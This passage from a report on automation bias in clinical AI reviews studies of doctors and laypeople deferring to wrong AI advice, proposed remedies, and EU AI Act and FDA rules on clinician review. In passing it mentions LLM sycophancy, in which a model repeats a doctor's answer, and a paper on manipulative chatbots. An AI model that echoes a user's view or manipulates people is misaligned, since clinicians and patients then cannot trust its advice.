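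Wrong AI advice can harm patients who consult the software themselves or patients whose doctors rely on it. Suppose software wrongly judges a woman's mole to be harmless. If she asked a chatbot herself, she knows where the answer came from and can still show the mole to a doctor. But she may not bother, and then no doctor examines the mole and no medical record mentions it. If her doctor used the software and deferred to it, she believes she has had a doctor's opinion. She may not know software was involved, so she has no particular reason to seek another opinion. Experiments on laypeople are evidence about the first situation, and only experiments on clinicians can show how common the second might be.

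Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues published a study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, with nearly 800 participants ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, participants looked at images of skin conditions with and without an AI's prediction. The prediction came in one of four forms: with a confidence level and no explanation, with similar images, with a heatmap of the important areas, or with a plain-language explanation from an LLM.

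Laypeople judged more accurately whether a mole was cancerous with every form of help, mainly because they got better at recognising harmless moles. The LLM's explanations had the largest effects, both good and bad. According to Columbia DBMI, they raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations would help laypeople overall only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. The AI in the study was accurate enough for laypeople to benefit overall.

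The laypeople didn't seem to use the explanations to tell good predictions from bad ones. They trusted the LLM whether it was right or wrong, and they found its vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had its help.

Clinicians had the harder task of listing the possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Wrong predictions did not lower their accuracy, even with a persuasive explanation. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and the LLM's explanations helped them less than any other kind. Xu interprets this to mean that doctors test an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople may treat the explanation as evidence.

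This is plausible, but the two groups are hard to compare because their tasks differed. Laypeople answered a yes-or-no question, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer was wrong, whereas a clinician listing possible diagnoses can add the AI's suggestion and still keep the right one. Better evidence that experience helps comes from medical students, who did the same task as the physicians and deferred to wrong advice more often.

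Laypeople and physicians both deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first. This can be consistent with the finding that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, because that finding is an average over the different arrangements and could hide a loss in one of them. But the order effect makes it too simple to say that physicians resist wrong AI advice.

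Seeing the AI's advice before making their own judgment seems to have made both the physicians in this study and the clinicians in Everett's trial follow it more. This helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong, and Everett's vignettes mostly showed the benefit. However, the radiologists in Pesapane's mammography experiment followed wrong advice almost as often when they had judged first, so the size of the order effect probably depends on the task.

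It is debatable whether laypeople who follow a wrong prediction show automation bias. Those who did worst without help deferred most, and following the AI was often sensible for them. Someone who can't tell a melanoma from a freckle has little basis for rejecting the software's prediction. The term fits better when a person gave up a right answer, or when anyone could see something odd about the image. People did much better than the AI on images with atypical symptoms or unrelated features, so deferring does the most harm in those cases.

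Laypeople largely follow the software, so they also repeat its mistakes. A version of the model designed to reduce bias against darker skin improved laypeople's accuracy and narrowed the gap between skin tones. Improving the model may therefore help laypeople more than improving its explanations.

Help with a diagnosis does not necessarily help a patient decide what to do. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a randomised study in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. They were right in 7.9% of cases with a web search, 22.8% with an AI tool and 36.2% when a panel of dermatologists secretly supplied the suggestions. The AI tool also made people more confident, though they were still wrong more than three quarters of the time. It did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

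Some patients take the AI's diagnosis to an appointment, where it can influence the doctor as well as the patient. If it is wrong, the doctor has to work out the correct diagnosis and also persuade the patient to give up the mistaken one. The doctor may also anchor on the AI's diagnosis without ever having opened the software.

### Older models and the errors that remain

These studies differ in where the advice came from and in how it went wrong:

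| Study | Source of the advice | Wrong advice | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, Pakistan | GPT-4o | Planted in three of six cases | Vignettes, advice optional |
| Prescribing, Australia | Simulated alerts | Planted, both missed and false alerts | Simulated prescribing system |
| Chest pain, US | GPT-4 | None planted | One patient on video |
| Breast imaging, Türkiye | GPT-4 Turbo, edited by radiologists | Planted in half of the readings | Written reports, online form |
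| Diagnosis, US | GPT-4 with special instructions | None planted | Vignettes, one-hour session |
| Skin disease | Image model, in some cases with an LLM | Some predictions wrong | Photographs |

All three studies with planted errors found that wrong advice made at least some groups do worse, but only the prescribing experiment compared wrong advice with no advice. The two US trials found that LLM advice improved decisions on average, but they were not designed to measure how doctors respond when the advice is wrong.

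None of these studies involved real patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came somewhat closer to practice, because its AI listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the physicians were still asking questions and forming their first ideas. The study reports a sign of over-reliance. If seeing advice early makes people defer to it, software that gives advice during a consultation deserves particular attention.

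Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the benefits found in the two US trials are probably out of date, and a current model might help more. The studies with planted errors are less dated, because their results depend on how people react to a wrong answer, not on how often the model gives one. But newer models may write more persuasively or indicate uncertainty more openly, and either could change how people react.

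When an AI system makes fewer errors, its users do not necessarily catch a larger share of them. Users may become less vigilant, as AHRQ warned, and Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. The remaining errors may also be harder for doctors to spot, because developers are likely to remove the obvious ones first.

The total harm can still fall. Suppose an old model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and doctors accept 40 of those errors. A new model is wrong in only 20 cases, but doctors have almost stopped checking and accept 16. The share of errors they accept has doubled from 40% to 80%, yet the number of patients affected has dropped from 40 to 16. Even if doctors accepted every error, only 20 patients would be affected.

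A smaller improvement may not reduce the number of patients affected. If errors fell from 100 to 80 and the share that doctors accepted rose from 40% to 60%, 48 patients would be affected instead of 40. The new model would look better in every test of the software alone, and only a study of doctors using it would reveal the problem. Such a study can soon go out of date. In the chest-pain case, the advice changed within a year while the product kept the same name.

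## Training, interface design and other remedies at the point of care

Even very good software sometimes gives wrong advice, so hospitals and designers have looked for ways to help clinicians reject it. These remedies target different causes of automation bias. Most take extra time, and some may also make clinicians less willing to accept good advice, an effect that few studies report separately.

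### Training in the limits of AI

Training is meant to correct the belief that the software rarely makes mistakes. A course might explain which patients a model performs poorly on, show examples of its errors and teach doctors to compare its answers with the patient's chart. Training doesn't change what the screen shows during a consultation, so the doctor has to remember to check.

The doctors in the Pakistani ChatGPT trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Because all of them had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. A direct test would give the course to a randomly chosen half of the doctors and then show everyone a mixture of right and wrong advice.

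The content of a training course may matter more than its length. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a "diagnostic time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition at the bedside. Clinicians probably learn more from being fooled in a simulation than from a lecture, but both proposals are untested.

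Doctors may not learn the same lesson from ordinary experience, since the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* failed to notice that a treatment did not work. The researchers had not told the physicians whether the AI was validated or experimental, and suspect the physicians assumed it was validated. Training could at least tell doctors which it is. But a 20-hour course for 500 doctors takes 10,000 working hours, and some of it will need repeating when the software changes.

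### Explanations, heatmaps and citations

Doctors often can't see why software produced a particular result, which makes a bad result harder to recognise. Explanations such as heatmaps are meant to solve this by showing the reasons.

Jabbour and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether explanations help clinicians detect a biased AI model, published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from a model with a systematic bias.

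Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they used the standard model with its explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss, although they did make the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians who understood what the explanation highlighted had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

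The models in that experiment are now old, but later results for heatmaps are no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The small gain from adding the heatmap could easily be due to chance. These are overall figures, so they don't show whether the heatmap helped anyone catch an error.

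One reason for these results may be that a heatmap doesn't save the radiologist much work. It shows where to look, but the radiologist still has to interpret what is there. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

An LLM's answer should be easier to check when it quotes a clinical guideline. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM that supports its answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the LLM's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from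 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians' ratings of the citations were closely related to what they did when they and the LLM disagreed:

| | At least one citation seen as supportive | No citation seen as supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

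The bottom row is worrying because the physicians had just inspected the evidence, a step many would skip in a busy clinic. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. But the row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not control how supportive the citations were. Some physicians may have found the wrong answer convincing first and then read the passage generously.

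### Confidence signals and the nudge trial

A confidence signal lets doctors focus their checking on the advice that most needs it. The best test is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from Pakistan that Qazi and five colleagues posted in June 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on each. In three vignettes, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

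The control group saw the advice alone. The treatment group also saw a two-part "nudge", which the trial's registered plan describes in detail. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, a traffic light rated the advice for each case. The software set the light's colour by averaging confidence scores for the advice from three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself).

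| Colour | Average confidence in the advice |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Reviewers blinded to group assignment scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that changing the screen can help doctors cope with wrong LLM advice, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

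The reported difference combines all six cases, so it doesn't show the nudge's separate effects on cases with wrong and correct advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was correct, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. But a gain of 20 points when the advice was wrong and a loss of 4.8 when it was correct would produce the same average. In a clinic where one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the second pattern would lower the average score by about 3.6 points. The trial also can't show which part of the nudge worked, or whether doctors with the nudge did better than they would have without any AI.

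The errors may also have been unusually easy for the traffic light to detect, because the researchers had inserted them and none of the three LLMs was rating its own mistakes. In practice, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and might well accept them, and models trained on similar text might agree with it.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) shows that checking for disagreement can miss errors. A small LLM answered medical exam questions eight times each. On one set of questions, all eight answers agreed in 746 cases, and in 100 of those (13.4%) the answer was wrong. Three models from different companies should share fewer errors than eight answers from one model, so the rate for the traffic light may be much lower. But the light will still be green when all the raters share a mistake.

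Labelling a wrong prediction as having low uncertainty could be worse than giving no label, because the label gives the doctor a reason not to check. In a survey for *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw some wrong predictions labelled this way. Explaining the sources of the uncertainty had mixed effects on their confidence in these predictions. Some became more confident because the explanation matched their own doubts about the case. The survey measured confidence, not clinical decisions, but it suggests that experts don't reliably recognise a misleading label. Labelling a correct prediction as highly uncertain may also lead a doctor to reject good advice.

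### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it or never examine the evidence properly. To prevent this, the software can hide its answer until the doctor has entered their own, then show it and let the doctor revise theirs.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that gradually broke down. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the study, it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first, and the others had to commit to their own before seeing it.

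Judging cases before seeing the AI's answer did not help. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. In the last ten, participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Participants who judged first had not become less accurate in their unaided answers during the session, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

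Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software. An accuracy figure like the one in the nudge trial could have the same effect if it went out of date.

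The experiment is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because it had 24 people in each group and tested an extreme case, an AI that is wrong ten times in a row. Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites earlier work in which methods such as judging first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, judging first made almost no difference.

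The main drawback of having clinicians answer before seeing the AI's analysis is the extra time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. That gap could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out participants who had not followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds per case would add about half an hour over 20 cases.

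If the advice comes from an LLM, the software should also hide the doctor's answer from the model, which may otherwise repeat it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both judgements independently before the doctor or the model sees the other's, though nobody has tested this as a safeguard. Even if it doesn't reduce errors, a record of the doctor's first judgement lets a hospital see when advice changed a right answer to a wrong one.

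### Requiring a reason for acceptance

Accepting AI advice often takes one click, while rejecting it may mean more work and more responsibility. One remedy, meant to make doctors stop and think, is to require them to state what in the patient's case supports the advice before it takes effect.

No trial has directly tested a box that asks physicians for clinical reasons. The closest evidence comes from Liu and Wu's experiment, in which physicians did best when the software drew attention to responsibility at the moment they disagreed with the AI. That prompt concerned accountability, so a request for clinical reasons might work differently.

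The reasons doctors give for changing an assessment can show how they use AI advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents recorded why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, some said the output had helped them notice something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A hospital would want to know the difference because a resident who finds an overlooked spot has looked at the image again, while one who only feels reassured may not have.

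A busy doctor who has to enter a reason for a decision will soon learn which phrase the form accepts. If the software requires a reason only for rejecting the AI's advice, accepting it becomes the quickest way to finish the case. Giving a reason every time would be tedious, so a hospital might require one only for serious decisions or when the doctor has switched to the AI's answer.

### A second reader

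A second clinician can catch a mistake that the first one made through haste or misplaced trust. Breast screening already works this way in many countries. But if both readers see the same AI output, it may mislead both of them.

Suppose two readers each follow wrong advice 40% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will follow it in 16% of cases. If the same feature of the image misleads both readers, the figure could be close to 40%. The second reader should therefore judge without seeing the AI's output or the first reader's decision. ScreenTrustCAD provides the best evidence for this kind of separation. It hid the AI's output from both radiologists and had good results, though it did not isolate how much automation bias this prevented.

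Adding a second reader is expensive because each case needs another trained person. AI appeals to breast screening programmes largely because it reduces the need for second readers, as it did in MASAI. A hospital could limit the cost by sending only some cases to a second reader, such as those where the first reader abandoned an initial judgement to agree with the AI. This approach would still miss cases where the first reader barely looked.

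### Withholding advice where the AI is weak

The software can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, so that doctors can't make a commission error by following it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes showing a suggestion only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, partly because clinicians have to verify every suggestion they see.

That burden can be serious. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which is mainly about financial advice, cites a study of three radiology departments. In two of them, the radiologists found the AI's input so demanding that they stopped using it in their final judgements. Fewer and better suggestions might have kept their attention.

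It is difficult to decide when an AI system should withhold an answer. Wang and colleagues built a system that makes this decision when a model gives the same answer in all eight attempts. It compares the reasons behind the eight answers, then looks for contrary evidence and checks whether the model changes its answer. In their main test, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. The system answered about 55% of these questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% if it had answered them all.

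At those rates, the system would withhold about 63 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers and about 270 of the 646 right ones. Doctors would lose roughly four correct suggestions for every wrong one they were spared. That may be worthwhile if the wrong ones are dangerous and the doctors can manage without help. But an AI may be least certain about the difficult cases in which doctors most want advice.

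A lack of advice can mislead clinicians, as missing marks seem to have done with the older mammogram software. A system that withholds advice should therefore state plainly that it has not assessed the case. Otherwise, withholding advice could replace commission errors with omission errors.

### Rejecting more advice, good and bad

Several of these remedies work at least partly by making doctors more sceptical, which helps only if they doubt mainly the wrong advice. The results from Chanda and colleagues give a rough idea of the harm general scepticism could do. The physician was initially wrong and the LLM right in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in another 48. The table applies the two patterns of behaviour the researchers observed to all 219 disagreements.

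| Behaviour | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As when a citation seemed supportive | 131 | 31 | 100 |
| As when no citation seemed supportive | 58 | 4 | 54 |

The more sceptical behaviour would save 27 right answers but give up 73 corrections. It would be the better policy only if losing a right answer did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one. The calculation is crude, because the physicians were responding to different questions and a remedy wouldn't change their behaviour so uniformly. Scepticism would look better if the LLM were right much less often.

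Over-reliance on AI and aversion to it don't have to move in opposite directions. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured the two errors separately for two versions of an OpenAI model. Physicians made fewer errors of both kinds with the "agentic" version, which could carry out a series of steps by itself, than with the other version, which had an over-reliance rate of 27.4% and an aversion rate of 52.9%. The study didn't test warnings or training, but it shows why researchers should report both rates. A remedy that lowers one rate is a clear improvement if the other stays the same, but if the other rises, someone has to judge the relative harm of the two errors.

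### What a hospital can log

A hospital can check whether a remedy works on its own wards by recording how clinicians respond to advice. The software can log what it recommended, whether the clinician opened the advice, how long the decision took and whether the clinician accepted or overrode it. Each of the usual measures has more than one explanation:

| Measure | Possible good explanation | Possible bad explanation |
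|---|---|---|
| High acceptance rate | The advice is usually right | Clinicians accept it without checking |
| Short time to decision | The cases are easy | Clinicians have stopped looking |
| Many overrides | Clinicians catch the AI's errors | Clinicians reject good advice |

Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. One doctor accepts the 95 correct recommendations and rejects the five wrong ones. Another rejects five at random, and so will usually accept all or nearly all of the wrong ones. Both doctors accept 95 recommendations, but the first makes no errors and the second makes about ten. Acceptance also doesn't show that the advice changed a doctor's decision, since the doctor may have reached the same conclusion alone.

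The time a clinician spends using an AI tool is just as hard to interpret. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that clinicians used AICare, a tool for kidney and pregnancy care, in different ways depending on their expertise. The paper, written by the tool's makers, warns that junior clinicians may treat its output as a verified conclusion instead of a hypothesis to test. A short session could mean that a junior doctor did this or that an experienced one quickly checked the result that mattered. Recording which test results or images a clinician opened would be more informative, though opening a page doesn't prove that someone read it properly.

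Hospitals can also look for the AI's influence in physicians' notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, tested whether a classifier could tell notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, because a physician can accept a wrong conclusion and write it up in the usual way, and a few such cases would barely affect the overall result.

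To measure automation bias, a hospital could ask clinicians for their judgement before they see the AI's output in a sample of cases, then have specialists who haven't seen that output review the evidence available at the time. Later test results would help settle some disagreements. The sample should include cases where the clinician agreed with the AI from the start and cases where the AI gave no alert, because a review of overrides alone would miss most omission errors.

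## The doctor's review as a legal safeguard

Regulators rely on clinicians to review AI advice and reject it when it is wrong. Hospitals therefore have less choice about this review than about whether to log overrides or hide the AI's answer until doctors have given their own. David Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output before it takes effect. Automation bias is a failure of that review, so the strength of the safeguard depends on the rules for preventing such failures.

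### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14, on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, mainly binds the manufacturer. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a form that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
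- remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The clause on automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which describes most clinical decision support.

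Article 14's requirement that users be aware of automation bias is modest. A manufacturer could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course. In the Pakistani ChatGPT trial, wrong advice misled doctors even after 20 hours of training. Article 14 sets no limit on how much wrong advice users may follow, and it does not expressly require manufacturers to measure this. A strict regulator could still read the word "effectively" in the article as requiring evidence that ordinary users catch errors.

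Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 14 puts no duty on doctors themselves, because it requires the manufacturer to enable them to oversee the system. A tired radiologist who follows a wrong mark from the AI has not broken Article 14, though a court might find her negligent under national law.

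### A start date of August 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, delayed the application of Articles 14 and 26 to AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Until August 2028, the main relevant duty is a weaker one. Manufacturers and hospitals must already support their staff's "AI literacy", but the amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

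Some products will not come under Article 14 in 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The vast majority do, but manufacturers can certify some low-risk devices themselves. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative will usually not be covered either, because its maker does not sell it as a medical device.

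Products already on the market before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital could buy a new copy of a 2027 product in 2029, and Article 14 would not apply to it if the design was unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This could include many older products if public hospitals count as public authorities.

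The duty could also be narrowed before it applies. The amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit certain requirements because device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission can limit Article 14 this way, but not Article 26. Current device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use but doesn't mention automation bias, so the Commission would have to judge whether that general duty is equivalent.

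A planned revision of device law could have a larger effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would make device law the main set of rules for medical AI by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Articles 14 and 26 of the Act apply directly to products under Section A laws, but they are not among the few provisions that apply to products under Section B laws.

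The move would not necessarily remove the requirements for manufacturers. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would update the requirements in device law, taking the AI Act into account. An earlier version that lawmakers considered would have transferred the AI Act's requirements into device law, according to *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* by Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, which independently assess higher-risk devices.

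The hospital's duty looks less secure. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to copy the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and several manufacturer duties into machinery law, but it did not require the same for Article 26. If the same happens to medical devices, manufacturers will still have to address automation bias, but hospitals will lose the explicit duty to give reviewers training, authority and support.

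Lawmakers have not settled the matter. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. Member states adopted their own position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that this position would weaken safety requirements for AI. Article 14 is due to bind medical devices in August 2028, but a revised device law could replace it before then.

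### The FDA's test for reviewable advice

In the United States, automation bias helps determine which software the FDA regulates. A 2016 law excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

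The guidance discusses automation bias under this last condition. The FDA's definition covers commission and omission errors, and the agency considers the bias worse in urgent situations, when users lack the time to weigh other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore can't meet the condition. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same program would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

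The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision is time-critical. The examples suggest that it depends on the patient's condition, not the clinic's schedule. A choice between cholesterol drugs is not urgent, so the FDA assumes the doctor has time to review the advice, even if the whole appointment lasts eight minutes.

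To make review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and on which patients. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data in the case at hand. The FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice. The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods.

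This is a sensible way to separate a list of guideline treatments, which a doctor can look up, from an opaque score. But the test concerns whether the software enables review, and nobody has to check afterwards whether doctors do the review. Software that passes also falls outside the FDA's device rules, so the agency gives the least oversight to the software it most expects doctors to check. Seeing the basis for advice is also not enough. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who had inspected an LLM's citations still gave up correct answers.

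Most of the imaging products discussed earlier fail the test immediately because they analyse images, so they remain devices. The guidance does not explain what their manufacturers should do about automation bias.

### The case for relying on review

A clinician may know things about the patient that the software does not. A fast pulse means less if the patient has just run up the stairs, but a program that works from the record can't account for that if nobody entered it. Clinicians are also accountable, since a patient can question them and a professional regulator can discipline them. They can also reject the software's recommendations. If every recommendation needs a person's approval, a fault in widely used software can harm many patients only if clinicians approve its faulty recommendations many separate times. Clinicians do reject recommendations in practice, as radiologists in the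 German screening programme did with more than half of the safety-net alerts.

The best reply is that a clinician can have all these abilities and not use them. Knowing the patient helps only if the doctor compares that knowledge with the software's advice, and a radiologist who never meets the patient may know little beyond the images and the referral. Accountability could also make a doctor more reluctant to overrule the software. And if the same output persuades most of the doctors who review it, their approvals are not independent checks.

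### Two critiques of the human in the loop

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues criticise reliance on doctors' review in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026 and excerpted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They call the human in the loop "symbolic reassurance" more than substantive protection. They argue that time pressure and institutional constraints prevent clinicians from questioning the AI's output properly, and that automation bias makes this worse. In many poorer countries, doctors have so many patients that a rule requiring constant human review is unrealistic and may add risk.

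They also argue that AI can amplify existing inequalities, and that a single reviewer may not detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. More careful checking would not solve this problem. Suppose a program misses a disease in 20% of patients from one group and 10% of everyone else. If a doctor sees three patients with the disease from that group each year, she should expect the program to miss 0.6 cases a year instead of 0.3. She could not distinguish this difference from chance, but someone with data from fifty hospitals could.

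Defenders of review can fairly object that "symbolic" is too strong. In most of the experiments described earlier, people rejected at least some wrong advice, so abolishing review would let those errors through. The viewpoint also draws partly on social and political theory, which can't show how often review is nominal on real wards. But the viewpoint doesn't propose abolishing review. It calls for AI to be one input to a clinical discussion, for communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and for the organisations that design and deploy the software to bear more of the liability. The disagreement is mainly about whether review is enough by itself.

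W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would eventually rely much less on the doctor's review. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument, which begins with faults that a doctor can't see. One program for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. The racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, so a doctor often can't tell whether a program suits a particular patient.

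Price argues that national regulators leave much of the checking to hospitals and clinicians, and that smaller hospitals without specialist staff leave their share to clinicians. Medical schools can teach doctors more about AI, but he expects automation bias and heavy workloads to remain. For now, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and continued monitoring. In the long run, he wants developers to show that their software works safely with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of its output.

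The strongest objection is that good average performance doesn't protect an unusual patient. Without a reviewer, an audit might find the error only after the patient has been harmed. In the German simulation where nobody read the images tagged "normal", screening missed 20 cancers that radiologists had found.

Review can also do harm. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, doctors who reviewed the software's advice made ten more errors than the software alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) makes a similar point about real systems, which on complex reasoning tasks can outperform doctors who have access to them, but it concedes that tests of such tasks cover only part of clinical practice. Price's plan is most convincing for a narrow task where the images or data contain nearly everything relevant, and less so where the doctor has to examine the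 patient or ask what happened.

Neither critique specifies what adequate review would require. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four conditions. The table compares these conditions with the rules.

| Condition | EU AI Act | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Manufacturer enables understanding; hospital assigns trained people | Plain-language account of data, methods and testing |
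| Time to assess the output | No minimum, though the hospital must give "necessary support" | Excludes time-critical tools from the exemption |
| Authority to challenge it | Hospital assigns people with authority | Assumes that clinicians use their own judgement |
| Ability to intervene | Reviewer can override or stop the system | Assumes that the clinician makes the final decision |

The largest gap in both sets of rules is that neither requires the hospital to schedule time for review. If a doctor receives 60 recommendations a day and each takes two minutes to check, proper review takes two hours. Without that time, a trained reviewer with full authority may still approve most advice at a glance.

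### The doctor as a "liability sink"

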